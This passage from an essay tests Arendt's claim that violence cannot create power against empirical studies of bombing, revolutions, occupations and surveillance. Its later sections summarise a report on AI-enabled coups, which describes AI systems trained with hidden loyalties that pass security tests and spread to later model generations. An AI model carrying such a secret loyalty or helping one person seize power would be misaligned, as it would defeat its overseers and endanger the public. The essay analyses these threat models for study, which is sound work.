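Arendt quotes Frantz Fanon's claim that the practice of violence "binds men together as a whole", and she agrees that the bond is real. She compares it to brotherhood on the battlefield, which is more intense than friendship and moves people to their most selfless deeds. But she thinks no human relationship is more transitory, because it exists only while the lives of those who share it are in immediate danger. She knows of no state founded on such a bond, and she considers it an illusion to hope that a new community and a "new man" will come out of it.

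Algeria's history partly supports Arendt's argument. The National Liberation Front split into warring factions in the summer of 1962, when the country became independent. Ahmed Ben Bella won with the backing of troops who had spent much of the war across the borders. Their commander, Houari Boumédiène, deposed him three years later.

Still, the reply proves less than Arendt thought. Every gathering eventually breaks up, and in *The Human Condition* she says that promises hold people together afterwards. Fighters can make promises too, and an anticolonial war may give them years to do so. The Algerian war lasted more than seven years, during which the Front collected taxes and ran its own courts. If a short-lived feeling could not lead to lasting power, that would count equally against the peaceful demonstrations she admired.

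Arendt herself had once hoped for something like this. In November 1941, as Bernstein recounts, she wrote in the New York weekly *Aufbau* that Jews from all over the world should form an army and fight Hitler under their own flag. Her headline asked whether this would be the beginning of a Jewish politics. A defender could say that she cared mainly about the public demand for the army, which would have been a joint political act. But the demand was for a chance to fight together, and she expected a people's political life to start there.

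People may be bound by the shared risk rather than by the violence. The pacifist Barbara Deming claimed that almost every passage of Fanon's book would still make sense with "violence" replaced by "radical and uncompromising action". But Tom Whyman, in *Fanon, Violence, and Spontaneous Freedom* (2026), argues that colonised people can express their free agency only through violence. That is too strong for Algeria, where people also held a general strike in 1957 and filled the streets of Algiers in December 1960. Soldiers broke the strike and shot at the demonstrators, however, so it is easy to see why many Algerians trusted only guns.

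Violence can bind a person to a group in a way that a demonstration usually doesn't. According to Arendt, illegal groups often require a recruit to do something irrevocable before they trust him. Someone who has killed a policeman can't go home, so he stays in the group for fear of punishment. By her third premise, that is compliance, not support.

Oranlı complains that Arendt treats violence as either a means to an end or an end in itself, and wrongly puts Fanon's account of it in the second group. For Fanon, armed struggle was a means to independence that also changed the people who took part. The complaint is fair, since Arendt lists Fanon among the few serious authors who glorified violence for its own sake, although she concedes in a footnote that he had more doubts about it than his admirers did. He had warned that sheer brutality, if unchecked, would defeat a movement within weeks.

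Arendt has a better case against Fanon's habit of describing violence as a living force. She argues that when people think of society as a patient, the sicker it seems, the more likely they are to let the surgeon decide. Frazer and Hutchings (2008) criticize both writers on other points in *On Politics and Violence*, but they consider her rejection of this picture well founded.

### What Arendt grants to violence

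Arendt was not a pacifist, and she did not think violent people were necessarily irrational. She observes that people do not get enraged at an earthquake, but they do when they suspect that someone could change their conditions and has not. Sometimes, she thinks, only a sudden violent act, done without argument or thought for the consequences, can put an injustice right. Her example is Billy Budd. She adds that such acts conflict with the constitutions of civilised communities, and calls them antipolitical.

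Naranch (2015), in *Recognizing Rage and Legitimate Acts of Violence*, thinks Arendt failed to apply this insight to Black students and anticolonial movements because she had no notion of structural violence, the harm that racist institutions do. Calling an unequal school system violent would blur Arendt's definition, since it involves no weapon. But Naranch is right that Arendt's sympathy was uneven. Arendt readily saw justice in Billy Budd's rage, but she listed "soul courses" and instruction in Swahili among the worthless concessions that campus violence could win.

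Because no one can foresee the long-term results of an action, Arendt argues that violence is rational only when it pursues short-term goals. It does not advance a revolution or any other historical cause, but it can draw attention to a grievance, so she calls it more a weapon of reform than of revolution. As examples, she notes that France passed its most radical education law since Napoleon after the student riots of 1968, and that reports on student life and faculty housing at Columbia University sat ignored in the president's office until the uprising there. She also cites Conor Cruise O'Brien, who quoted a nineteenth-century Irish agitator as saying that violence is sometimes the only way to get a hearing for moderation.

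Arendt says that violence pays, but "it pays indiscriminately". Administrators who want the trouble to stop will grant whatever is easiest, even if the demand is foolish, and put off the structural changes that matter. If people who use violence do not win quickly, they may lose and also leave others readier to use it. She thinks the most probable result of practising violence is "a more violent world".

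Her concession about grievances leaves a way for violence to help create power. Suppose a few tenants smash the landlord's office windows, and the newspapers finally report that the building has had no heating for two winters. Families who had never heard of the tenants' association might read the story and join. Some of them would not have joined without the broken windows, even though no one had threatened them and the damage itself would not be part of the association's power.

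## Evidence from wars, uprisings and revolutions

The example of the tenants with the broken windows is imaginary, so it shows only that violence could help to create power. Only real wars and uprisings can show whether it ever does. If it does, Arendt's claim is false on the causal reading, which says that violence never brings power about.

Researchers have rarely set out to measure power in Arendt's sense. They count attacks, taxes, territory or years in office, and a regime can do well on all of these while most of its people detest it. So we have to ask what the numbers in each study represent.

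### American bombing in South Vietnam

The best test comes from the Vietnam War, which Arendt was writing about. Some of its planners believed that violence could produce support. Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, thought a "ruthless projection" would convince peasants that the Saigon government was the wave of the future. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that heavy bombing would drive peasants into the cities, where a rural revolution could not reach them. Sceptics expected the bombing to drive peasants to join the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents.

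American planners in Vietnam tended to bomb places where the insurgency was already growing, so comparing bombed places with unbombed ones cannot show the effect of bombing. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, used wartime records to get around this problem. From July 1969, American advisers regularly answered 169 questions about the security, politics and economy of each hamlet. A mainframe computer turned the answers into a security score from 1 (very insecure) to 5 (very secure), which planners consulted when they chose where to bomb.

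The computer sorted most of the questions into 19 topics. For each topic, it first treated the five grades as equally likely, then updated their probabilities with each answer using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence. It used the final probabilities to calculate an average grade and rounded that to a whole number, so 4.4999 became 4 and 4.5001 became 5. It then combined the 19 rounded numbers, two or three at a time, into one overall score, which was all that planners saw. Dell and Querubin explain on VoxEU that the machine never saved or printed the unrounded figures because of computing limits.

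Two hamlets could therefore be almost equally safe and get different scores. Suppose there were only two topics. If a hamlet has 4.7 on one and 4.5 on the other, these round to 5 and 5, and it scores 5 overall. If its neighbour has 4.7 and 4.49, these round to 5 and 4, and it scores 4. Planners would have been more likely to bomb the neighbour, though the two differed by only a hundredth of a point on one topic.

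Dell and Querubin rebuilt the unrounded scores from the original answers and compared hamlets just below a threshold with those just above it. The two groups were alike beforehand. In 1969, when the computer produced scores but nobody sent them to the planners, hamlets just below a threshold were bombed no more than those just above it. Commanders do not seem to have used the scores to decide where to send ground troops, ships or aid teams. Bombing is therefore the most likely reason for any later difference between the two groups.

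The large estimate is extrapolated from a small difference. Between the scoring and the American withdrawal, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near people's homes was 4.4 percentage points higher in hamlets just below a threshold than in those just above it. The estimates imply that the hamlets just below were also about 4.5 points more likely to have a squad of local guerrillas. One extra month of strikes in every hundred therefore made a squad about one point more likely. At that rate, a hamlet with the average amount of bombing, strikes in 26 months out of a hundred, would be about 27 points more likely to have a squad than a hamlet with no strikes.

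The table gives the main results on this basis, with the term from Arendt's vocabulary that comes closest to each measure.

| Measure | Average in the sample | Effect of average bombing (percentage points) | Closest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong squad of local guerrillas | 38% | +27 | The insurgents' power |
| Active Viet Cong political branch | 25% | +25 | The insurgents' power |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 | Violence |
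| Viet Cong extortion of residents | 27% | +23 | Compliance under threat |
| Village government collects taxes systematically | 70% | −25 | Compliance, perhaps support |
| All village committee posts filled | 84% | −21 | Helpers |
| Access to primary school | 88% | −16 | An institution in working order |
| Households active in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 | Power |

These results are strong evidence against Rostow's view. Bombing on behalf of the Saigon government left that government with less tax revenue, fewer village officials and fewer people in the organisations it wanted to encourage. The migration Huntington described did not happen on any large scale either. Arendt would have expected this damage to the government.

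But the same results refute the strict causal reading, that violence never brings power about. If a squad of neighbours who have joined an insurgency is a group acting together, then American violence created power for the other side. Viet Cong organisers formed the squads and the bombs only gave people a reason to listen, which is consistent with the claim that violence is no part of what power consists of. The causal claim still fails, because without the bombs many of those squads would not have existed.

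Not all of the insurgents' growth was power. Extortion also grew, and the Viet Cong drafted some fighters against their will. When the RAND Corporation interviewed 2,400 defectors and prisoners in the 1960s, volunteers were more likely than draftees to report a grievance against the government, such as its troops having killed a relative. The volunteers fit Arendt's idea of support better than the draftees.

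The figures are also imprecise. Given the study's margins of error, the effect on guerrilla squads could be anywhere from about 5 to about 49 points. The method covers only hamlets that planners bombed because of the rounding, typically with little intelligence about who was there. The results may have been different where planners knew of an important target and would have bombed anyway.

Arendt thought violence could destroy power, but the American bombing in Vietnam did not destroy the Viet Cong's. A threat works only if people can comply and are safer when they do. The landlord's men with clubs succeeded because a tenant who paid was safe. American leaflets told villagers to expect "death from the sky" if they let the Viet Cong use their village, but unarmed people could not expel armed guerrillas, and bombs fell on villagers whether or not they had tried. The bombing also made hamlets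 less secure, which lowered their next security score and brought more bombs.

Dell and Querubin also compared two neighbouring military regions. The Marines commanded the northern one, where they stationed small units in villages, worked with local police, and built schools and clinics. The army commanded the southern one and relied on large sweeps and artillery. Of 302 hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary, those on the Marines' side were 56 points less likely to have armed Viet Cong present and 48 points less likely to suffer an attack. In surveys over a wider area, people in the Marines' region were 39 points more likely to say their community felt no hostility to the United States, and 14 points more likely to have full confidence in the South Vietnamese government.

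However, the Viet Cong's political branch was equally active on both sides of the boundary. The Marines reduced the insurgents' violence but apparently not their organisation, which is closer to what Arendt means by power. Local government and civic life did not work detectably better on the Marines' side either. The Marines were also heavily armed and differed from the army in other ways, so the comparison is between more and less violence, and those other differences may have affected the results.

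Bombardment does not always backfire. Dell and Querubin cite a study of Chechnya by the political scientist Jason Lyall, who compared villages that Russian artillery had shelled with similar ones it had not. He treated the choice of villages as close to random, because the gunners were often drunk and fired at random intervals. Insurgent attacks fell substantially in the shelled villages. This is strong evidence that indiscriminate violence can suppress an insurgency, but not that it can win support, because Lyall counted attacks rather than opinions, and a village may stop sheltering fighters out of terror. Arendt's theory allows for both this result and the Vietnamese one but cannot predict which will occur.

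### Armed and unarmed campaigns

The Vietnamese evidence concerns governments that use violence against an insurgency, while Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, studies people who try to overthrow governments. According to Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, the research began when workshop participants challenged Chenoweth to prove that violence worked better. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected data on 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that unarmed campaigns had succeeded about twice as often as armed ones.

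Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the list to 2019, bringing it to 628 campaigns to remove a national leader or win territorial independence. Of these, 325 were overwhelmingly unarmed. A campaign counts as a success if its actions achieved its aim within a year of its peak. Among the 565 campaigns that had ended, 51 per cent of the unarmed ones and 26 per cent of the armed ones succeeded outright. Another 16 per cent of the unarmed and 12 per cent of the armed had limited success, and the rest failed.

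"Success" here means that a ruler fell or a territory became independent. In Arendt's terms, it measures the end of someone else's power, but not whether the winners had power of their own. Armed groups succeeded in about a quarter of cases, as Arendt would expect, since she thought violence was good at destroying. Chenoweth's turnout figures come closer to measuring power because they count people who acted together. So does the finding that democracy was more likely to take hold, and peace to last, after civil resistance than after civil war.

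Chenoweth explains the gap by the number of people who take part. Far more people will join a strike or a march than a guerrilla band, and a large, varied movement has friends and relatives among the people the ruler relies on. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators. In South Africa, white business owners came out in favour of change after years of strikes and boycotts. In both cases, people the ruler relied on withdrew their support, which is the mechanism at the centre of Gene Sharp's theory of consent.

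The results also suggest that Arendt was too pessimistic in predicting that Gandhi's methods would end in massacre against rulers harsher than the British. Chenoweth reports that most regimes responded brutally to unarmed protest, that this often drew larger crowds, and that unarmed campaigns did better than armed ones even after adjusting for regime type, repression and military capacity. Arendt's prediction was right in Syria and Bahrain in 2011. Hardly any campaigns began under Stalin or Hitler, so the list provides little evidence about her worst cases.

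That gap is part of a wider problem with the data. A movement that the police break up after its second meeting leaves few traces, so lists of campaigns mostly contain those that had already grown large. In Arendt's terms, researchers start counting only after a group has shown that it can act together, so they cannot see how often violence prevents one from forming. If secret police are better at stopping unarmed groups early than armed ones, the recorded success rate of unarmed campaigns is too high.

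Critics also point out that people do not choose their methods at random. Rebels may take up arms because their government has already made strikes and marches impossible, and such governments are the hardest to overthrow by any method. Chenoweth's adjustments reduce this problem but cannot remove it, because nobody can measure everything that makes a government hard to overthrow.

It is also hard to classify movements as violent or nonviolent. The South African movement had an armed wing, and crowds in many "nonviolent" uprisings have thrown stones, burned police stations and fought with officers. The sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in 2018 that riots were associated with political liberalisation in countries that were not democracies. For testing Arendt, this is the best challenge to Chenoweth, because it suggests that some violence may help a movement that relies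 mainly on numbers. It does not show that rioting brings more people in, since riots may be more common where a movement is already large and angry.

Since 2010, fewer than 34 per cent of unarmed campaigns and only 8 per cent of armed ones have succeeded. The rate for unarmed campaigns was 65 per cent in the 1990s. Chenoweth attributes the decline mainly to the movements themselves, which have become smaller and rely too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes. Average peak participation fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent since 2010. Governments have also learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence before they have broad backing. Rulers who do this presumably expect violence to cost a movement supporters, which is close to Arendt's view.

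### War and the European state

In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), the historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European states grew out of war, and that their rulers resembled racketeers, who create a danger and then charge people for protection from it. He offered this account as an alternative to the idea of a social contract, which makes him a natural opponent for Arendt.

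In Tilly's account, a lord fights his rivals for territory. Fighting costs money, so he taxes the people he controls and borrows from merchants. To collect the taxes he needs officials, account books and courts, and to keep collecting them he has to disarm or buy off other lords. None of the lords planned to build a state, but after a few centuries the survivors had one. French royal debt, for example, grew from a loan of 200,000 francs in 1522, which paid for a war over Milan, to about 3 billion francs in 1715. British taxes rose from 15 to 24 per cent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars. Tilly admitted that his essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name", but others have since tested parts of it.

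In *War Did Make States*, Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023) matched records of conflicts to maps of European borders between 1490 and 1790. They found that war contributed significantly to the territorial growth of states, both across Europe as a whole and in analyses of single states and pairs of states. Territory is a measure of control, and a conquered province falls inside the new border whether its people welcome the conqueror or hate him. The result therefore supports Tilly's claim that war made states without contradicting Arendt's distinction between violence and power.

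Rulers cannot collect taxes for centuries by threats alone. Tilly wrote that no monarch could govern a population beyond the scale of a small city-state with his own armed men. Before the French Revolution, every European government relied on local landowners and magistrates and won them over with tax exemptions, honours and pensions. When ordinary people resisted taxes and conscription vigorously enough, rulers conceded rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies.

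An assembly that can refuse the king money is a good example of power in Arendt's sense. On Tilly's account, its members owed their standing to their ability to organise and refuse together. But they could bargain only because the king wanted money for war, and in that sense war helped bring the assembly about.

Cox, Dincecco and Onorato (2025) support this division of credit in *Warfare, Fiscal Gridlock, and State Formation During Europe's Military Revolution*. They found that the effect of war depended on the institutions a country already had. Where one body controlled taxes and another controlled spending, each could block the other, and war pushed countries out of this deadlock towards either absolute monarchy or parliamentary government. Where the monarch was already absolute, war did not bring the same reforms.

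Latin America has long been the standard counterexample to Tilly's argument that war builds states, because its wars were few and its governments paid for them with foreign loans and customs duties. *Beyond Colonialism* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) introduces the book *Bringing War Back In*, which argues that who won matters more than how often countries fought. Paraguay lost a catastrophic war to Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay in 1870 but survived as a state, and the gap in capacity between the winners and the loser opened up over the following decades. The fighting alone does not easily explain this delay. Victory and defeat probably determined which politicians and policies lasted, and governments then built state capacity in peacetime.

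### Regimes that came out of violent revolutions

The strongest evidence against Arendt comes from revolutionary dictatorships. In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, the opening chapter of *Revolution and Dictatorship*, Levitsky and Way (2022) identified twenty regimes since 1900 that came out of a violent social revolution. They define this as a revolution in which a mass movement from outside the state overthrows the old regime, the old army and police collapse, and the new rulers try to transform society. The list includes Russia, China, Vietnam, Cuba and Iran, but leaves out military coups and the peaceful revolutions of 1989.

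*Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, by Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, is a statistical study of all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015. Of the regimes that came out of social revolutions, 71 per cent lasted thirty years or more, compared with 19 per cent of the others. Their yearly rate of breakdown was barely a fifth of that of other dictatorships, and the advantage remained after adjusting for wealth, growth, oil and regime type.

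Levitsky and Way think the violence after the revolution matters most. New revolutionary governments are usually weak, and they provoke powerful enemies by seizing property or trying to export the revolution. Seventeen of the twenty faced a civil or foreign war. A war can destroy the regime, as it did in Hungary in 1919, in Cambodia and in Afghanistan under the first Taliban government. If the regime survives, the war leaves it with a united leadership, a loyal army and police, and no rival organisations. Levitsky and Way call these the three pillars of a durable dictatorship.

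Two of the pillars, the destruction of independent organisations and a loyal army and police, are consistent with Arendt's account. She said violence could destroy power, and destroying churches, unions, parties and landowners' associations does that. A loyal army and police are armed helpers. Survival in office is also a poor measure of support, because a government whose opponents cannot organise may last a long time without it. But Arendt's idea that an impotent regime can last if nobody tests it hardly applies to Vietnam's government, which fought France and then the United States over three decades.

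The united leadership is the real problem for Arendt. She thought a small, well-organised group could rule an empire, and a party leadership that holds together for decades is such a group. Vietnam's Communist leadership had no defections throughout the war against the United States, and Cuba's had none when the Soviet Union collapsed and the Cuban economy with it. Arendt had called the comradeship of people in shared danger the most transitory of bonds, but in these cases it seems to have lasted for a generation.

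Arendt could answer that the danger lasted too. Cuba's leaders still had what Levitsky and Way call a siege mentality in the early 2000s, and Tilly observed that governments often exaggerate or invent foreign threats. On this view, the comradeship lasts as long as its members can believe they are under attack, and rulers have good reason to keep them believing it. This is a fair reply, but she would give up most of her case against Fanon by making it, because if leaders can keep the sense of danger alive for forty years, a bond that depends on danger can hold a state together.

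It is also unclear how much of the unity was support. Levitsky and Way measure it by the absence of defections, and they argue that Stalin's purges showed how cohesive his party was, since he killed so many of its members without causing a split. But silence in Moscow in 1937 is weak evidence of cohesion, because officials who expected to be arrested for speaking up would have kept quiet whatever they thought of him. The Vietnamese and Cuban cases are better evidence because, as Levitsky and Way note, neither leadership went through purges of this kind.

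The 2023 review *Revolution and Dictatorship* raises a different doubt about the book. Only six of the twenty regimes developed all three pillars. Five of those were plainly communist (the Soviet Union, China, Vietnam, Cuba and Albania), and whether the sixth, Angola, was communist is disputed. Levitsky and Way left out thirteen regimes because they were under foreign control, including those in Eastern Europe after 1945. Most of the East European regimes had the same three pillars and lasted about forty years without a revolution of their own. Communist methods of organisation may therefore explain much of what the book attributes to revolutionary violence.

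Violence did not come first in these regimes. Levitsky and Way's definition requires a mass movement, and they accept the common scholarly view that revolutions succeed only where the old state has already weakened. The Bolsheviks took over in 1917 from a government whose soldiers were deserting. Arendt argued similarly in *On Violence* that everything depends on the power behind the violence and that rebels win when the army stops obeying. An organised group committed the violence, which then removed the group's rivals. The later wars seem to have helped hold the group together, a contribution to power that the strict causal reading rules out.

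### Constitutions under occupation

In 1945 the Allies destroyed the governments of Germany and Japan by violence, and both countries later became stable democracies under constitutions that date from the occupation. If foreign armies can found a democracy, Arendt's claim that violence cannot create power looks weak.

The American, British and French military governors told the heads of the West German states to arrange for a constitution. The governors had to approve the result, but Germans wrote it. The state parliaments chose 65 delegates, who drafted the Basic Law between September 1948 and May 1949. Many of the politicians involved came from parties that the Nazis had banned in 1933, so the violence of the war had made room for groups that already existed. The Soviet Union had won the same war, and in its zone it installed a Communist government that needed tanks to put down an uprising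 in 1953 and a wall to keep its people from leaving. Germany's defeat alone therefore cannot explain why West Germans came to support their state.

West Germans' support for their political institutions also took a long time to develop. In 1959 the political scientists Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba asked people in several countries what made them proud of their nation. Only 7 per cent of West Germans mentioned their political institutions, compared with 85 per cent of Americans. By 1978 the West German figure had risen to 31 per cent. Some of that support was probably for the extraordinary prosperity of those years. But fear of the occupiers cannot explain the rise, because they had handed over most of their controls in 1955.

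In 2001 the United States and its allies removed the Taliban from power in Afghanistan. An assembly of Afghans adopted a constitution in 2004, and foreign troops and money upheld the new government for twenty years. In August 2021, as the Americans left, it fell within weeks, and many of its soldiers gave up without fighting. The government had far more weapons than the Taliban but, on Arendt's view, too few people willing to act together in its defence. However, many of its soldiers had also gone unpaid and lost the American air support they relied on.

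Japan is a harder case for Arendt than Germany. In February 1946 General Douglas MacArthur's staff rejected the Japanese government's constitutional proposals, wrote their own draft in about a week and pressed the cabinet to accept it. An elected parliament debated and amended the text that summer, but Americans had made the main decisions, and the cabinet had agreed to them under duress. Many Japanese nevertheless came to regard the constitution as their own, and it remained unaltered for at least the next seventy-five years despite repeated campaigns by conservative politicians to revise it.

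Arendt thought power gets its legitimacy from a founding act, but few Japanese took part in creating their postwar constitution, and those who did had little choice. If the constitution is legitimate now, it must be because people kept using it, voted under it and defended it after the occupying soldiers left. The same could be true of any state whose founding involved conquest. Continuing support would then matter more, and the founding less, than Arendt thought.

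## Enforcement by machines and the need for human helpers

When the Afghan army gave up in August 2021, it left most of its rifles and vehicles behind, and the Taliban collected them. Arendt had described this pattern in 1970, writing that "where commands are no longer obeyed, the means of violence are of no use." Governments, she argued, have always had such superior weapons that technical improvements make hardly any difference to a revolution's chances, but this advantage ends abruptly when soldiers and police are no longer prepared to use the weapons.

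### When soldiers refuse

Arendt's example is Hungary in 1956, where the arms changed hands within a few hours. On the evening of 23 October, government soldiers sent to the radio building in Budapest gave rifles to the crowd, and workers fetched more from depots and factories. Within days Colonel Pál Maléter, sent with tanks to fight the rebels, was fighting on their side.

Arendt's account ends there. On 4 November the Soviet army attacked Budapest, its soldiers carried out their orders, and about 2,500 Hungarians died in the rising. So a government needs people willing to fire its weapons, but they need not come from the country they police. Kings who distrusted their subjects used to hire foreign guards.

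Her other, smaller case is from Berkeley, where in May 1969 police and National Guardsmen with rifles and bayonets moved against unarmed students in a dispute over university land that people had turned into a park. Some Guardsmen openly fraternised with the students, and one threw down his arms and shouted, "I can't stand this any more." The authorities rushed him to a psychiatric examination, which found that he suffered from "suppressed aggressions". Arendt tells the story to ridicule that diagnosis, but it also shows how little one refusal achieves, since the other Guardsmen kept their weapons and the operation went on.

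In both cases the soldiers stood close enough to talk to the people they were supposed to fight. Arendt remarks that weapons become more inhuman and destructive as the distance between opponents grows. Distance probably also makes soldiers less likely to refuse orders, though drone pilots who watch a house for days before striking it have sometimes quit over what they saw.

The American political scientist Gene Sharp argued in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) that a ruler's control comes from sources outside the ruler: people's belief that he has a right to command, the number of people who work for him, their skills, the property he can use, and his ability to punish. All of these depend on cooperation, even punishment, because somebody has to make the arrests. People cooperate out of habit, fear, self-interest or a sense of duty, or because they doubt that they could do anything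 else. In Sharp's account, if enough of them refuse, the ruler loses control.

Sharp and Arendt reached similar conclusions from different definitions. For Sharp, subjects lend power to a ruler and take it back by disobeying. Arendt would say that the group had the power all along. Brian Martin, a social scientist who admires Sharp, objects that dividing society into rulers and subjects leaves out capitalism and bureaucracy, where most people give some orders and take others. The objection matters less for a firing squad than for an economy, because nobody gets shot if the soldiers refuse to shoot, whatever the wider structure.

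### Robot soldiers

Arendt wrote that only robot soldiers could change "this fundamental ascendancy of power over violence". They would eliminate the human factor completely and might let one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased. She took the idea from the engineer M. W. Thring's forecast in a 1968 collection on future weapons. Thring expected such robots "within a very few years", which was too early by at least half a century.

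The exception follows from her argument, so it doesn't depend on his date. A weapon that needs no crew removes the people who could refuse to use it. This is consistent with her remark that better weapons hardly matter, since a bigger bomb still needs a crew.

Suppose a government has 1,000 soldiers and needs 700 of them to clear a city square. It can still do so if 300 refuse, but not if 301 do. Now suppose that machines replace the soldiers, and that 30 of the government's 100 operators are enough to run them. Stopping the operation then takes 71 refusals. In general, the number of refusals needed to stop an operation is the number of people available, minus the number required, plus one.

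| | People available | People required | Refusals that stop the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 1,000 | 700 | 301 |
| Machines with operators | 100 | 30 | 71 |
| Machines without operators | 0 | 0 | None possible |

Suppose that 40 per cent of each group think the order is wrong and refuse it. 400 soldiers refuse, and the square stays full. Only 40 operators refuse, which leaves twice as many as the government needs. Opinion is the same in both groups, but it decides the outcome only among the soldiers. The government could also pick its operators from the old army, where it would need 30 willing people out of 1,000 instead of 700.

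The example leaves out how refusals spread. Soldiers standing in a line can see a comrade lower his rifle, and each refusal makes the next one easier. Operators in separate rooms may not know that anyone has refused.

The number of people a weapon needs is partly a design choice. If the operation needed all 100 operators, a single refusal would stop it, and designers sometimes build in such a dependence on purpose. American missile officers, for example, work in pairs so that neither can launch alone.

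### A workforce loyal to one person

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar extend the argument beyond soldiers to the officials and workers that even dictators rely on today. AI that surpasses the best human experts could replace all of them, and its makers could build it to put one person's instructions first, whereas a ruler has to earn a human helper's loyalty and keep earning it.

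They describe three routes to a coup. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with systems that put his orders first. Or the head of an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a system that passes every security test and acts on it only after the army has put it into its robots. If AI systems had already replaced the company's engineers, they could pass the loyalty on to each new generation without any other human knowing. Finally, a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to hack into the army's existing robots or to design weapons without workers who might blow the whistle. They might not need a large force, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest of the army from intervening.

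The supporters of such a coup would not be safe afterwards, because its leader could replace them too. Terror has usually had a limit, because a ruler who destroys his own officials paralyses his state. A ruler whose officials were machines would not face that limit.

Davidson and his colleagues say that all this would require AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. Models have since become much better at mathematics, programming and breaking into computers, and these gains are most directly relevant to the third route. Replacing soldiers also requires robots that can search a building or repair a vehicle, and no army is known to have them in significant numbers.

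If machines replaced all of a government's human helpers, the result would be close to the case Arendt calls One against All. Her claim that violence cannot create power would still hold, since people would obey the machines only under threat. But she also wrote that no government had ever rested exclusively on the means of violence, and this one would. Because it would need no helpers, its lack of power would not weaken it as it weakened the tyrants she had in mind.

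### Whether the builders can take the soldiers' place

Enforcement machines still need people to build them, program them, charge their batteries and replace their parts. Making the chips alone takes many thousands of skilled workers in several countries. One could therefore argue that automation changes who the helpers are, from soldiers to factory workers, but doesn't remove the need for human helpers that Arendt described.

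But a soldier refuses when he hears the order, while a factory worker who builds the machines has to refuse years earlier, when they are supposed to guard a border and nobody has mentioned using them in a city square. If she strikes on the day of the massacre, the machines already in the warehouse still work. Maintenance crews have more influence, because batteries run down within hours and parts fail within weeks, but a ruler may need only a few days to break up the opposition.

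After that, he could use the machines to compel the people who maintain them. Arendt thought a slave master needed the organised solidarity of other masters, but he would not, because the machines would take their place. The one defence of forced experts is to do the work badly in ways their guards cannot detect, and a ruler who knows no engineering would find that hard to prevent.

Davidson and his colleagues answer that AI could take over this work too. They cite an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 after mass production. Robots would still have to match human workers at mining, chipmaking and repairs, and every job they could not do would leave some people able to refuse to work. In an economy that needed no human labour, no one would have that power. But rulers would have much to gain well before that point, since each job they automate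 leaves fewer people to satisfy.

### An AI that refuses unlawful orders

If machines replace soldiers, perhaps the machines should be able to refuse orders. Forethought recommends that developers train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups. Many armies already expect soldiers to disobey plainly criminal orders, and this training would give AI systems the same duty.

Machines that refuse some orders would help in the clearest cases. An army would be harder to use for a coup if its robots would not fire on a parliament. But this protection differs in several ways from the human refusal it replaces.

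Unlike soldiers, copies of a model tend to respond to an order in the same way. Among 1,000 soldiers, each decides for himself, and 50 may refuse, or 500. If 1,000 robots run on the same model and receive the same order, probably nearly all or nearly none will refuse. A mistake in the model's training, or an order cleverly worded to look lawful, could make the whole force obey. Buying systems from several companies, which Forethought also recommends, would restore some of the variety.

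Conscience can also reject orders that the law allows. The Hungarian soldiers in 1956 disobeyed their own government, whose orders were as lawful as its other acts. A machine that checked only for legality might well have kept shooting. Forethought describes a similar gap in a hypothetical rushed military purchase, in which the makers train robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first. A president who can declare an emergency or appoint compliant judges may not even need to break the law.

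Finally, the people who control a model's training can retrain it to stop refusing, so they become the helpers whose support a ruler needs. There may be a few dozen of them, whereas an army has many thousands of soldiers. Forethought proposes outside audits and rules against any one person directing enough military AI to stage a coup, which would make a ruler depend on more people again.

An AI built to refuse orders would restore a check, but a different one from the check Arendt described. A soldier who lays down his rifle withdraws his support, and others may join him. A robot that won't fire is more like a safe with a time lock, which holds its owner to a decision people made earlier.

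### Cameras in place of informers

A ruler needs surveillance as well as weapons. Arendt wrote that even the totalitarian ruler depends on the secret police and its net of informers. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff in 1989 and perhaps 180,000 informers, in a country of sixteen million people. Any of them could lie, exaggerate, or stop turning up, which a camera cannot choose to do.

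Software replaces only part of what informers did, though. Informers also kept people from trusting one another, and a camera on a lamp post does not make people suspect their friends. Software that reads private messages comes closer to having that effect, but two people who leave their phones at home can still trust each other.

Information also has no effect until somebody acts on it. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The Stasi knew a great deal about the organisers, and thousands of police and soldiers stood ready, but they did not shoot.

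*AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, was an early attempt to measure what machines add to enforcement. They compared about 9,000 reports of unrest in China with almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. After unrest in an area, the local police bought more facial recognition software and more high-resolution cameras. The effect of these purchases was harder to measure, because police buy most where they expect trouble. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but not what the police bought years earlier. Weather that usually favours protest led to less protest in places that had bought more of the software.

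This is good evidence that surveillance reduces protest, but it doesn't show how. Police may have detained organisers beforehand, or people may have stayed at home because they expected the cameras to identify them. The counts come from news reports, so the effect would look too large if places with more cameras also suppressed more news. Fewer protests also do not mean more support for the government. In Arendt's terms, violence destroys power by keeping people from acting together, and the software helped to do this, although the cameras themselves hurt nobody.

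Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy Chinese facial recognition systems, especially in years when they had unrest at home. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argued that outsiders overrate the technology in China's surveillance, and that the system rests on the Communist Party's organisation and a huge number of people, including perhaps 15 million informers. If he is right, China has added cameras to its human helpers without replacing them.

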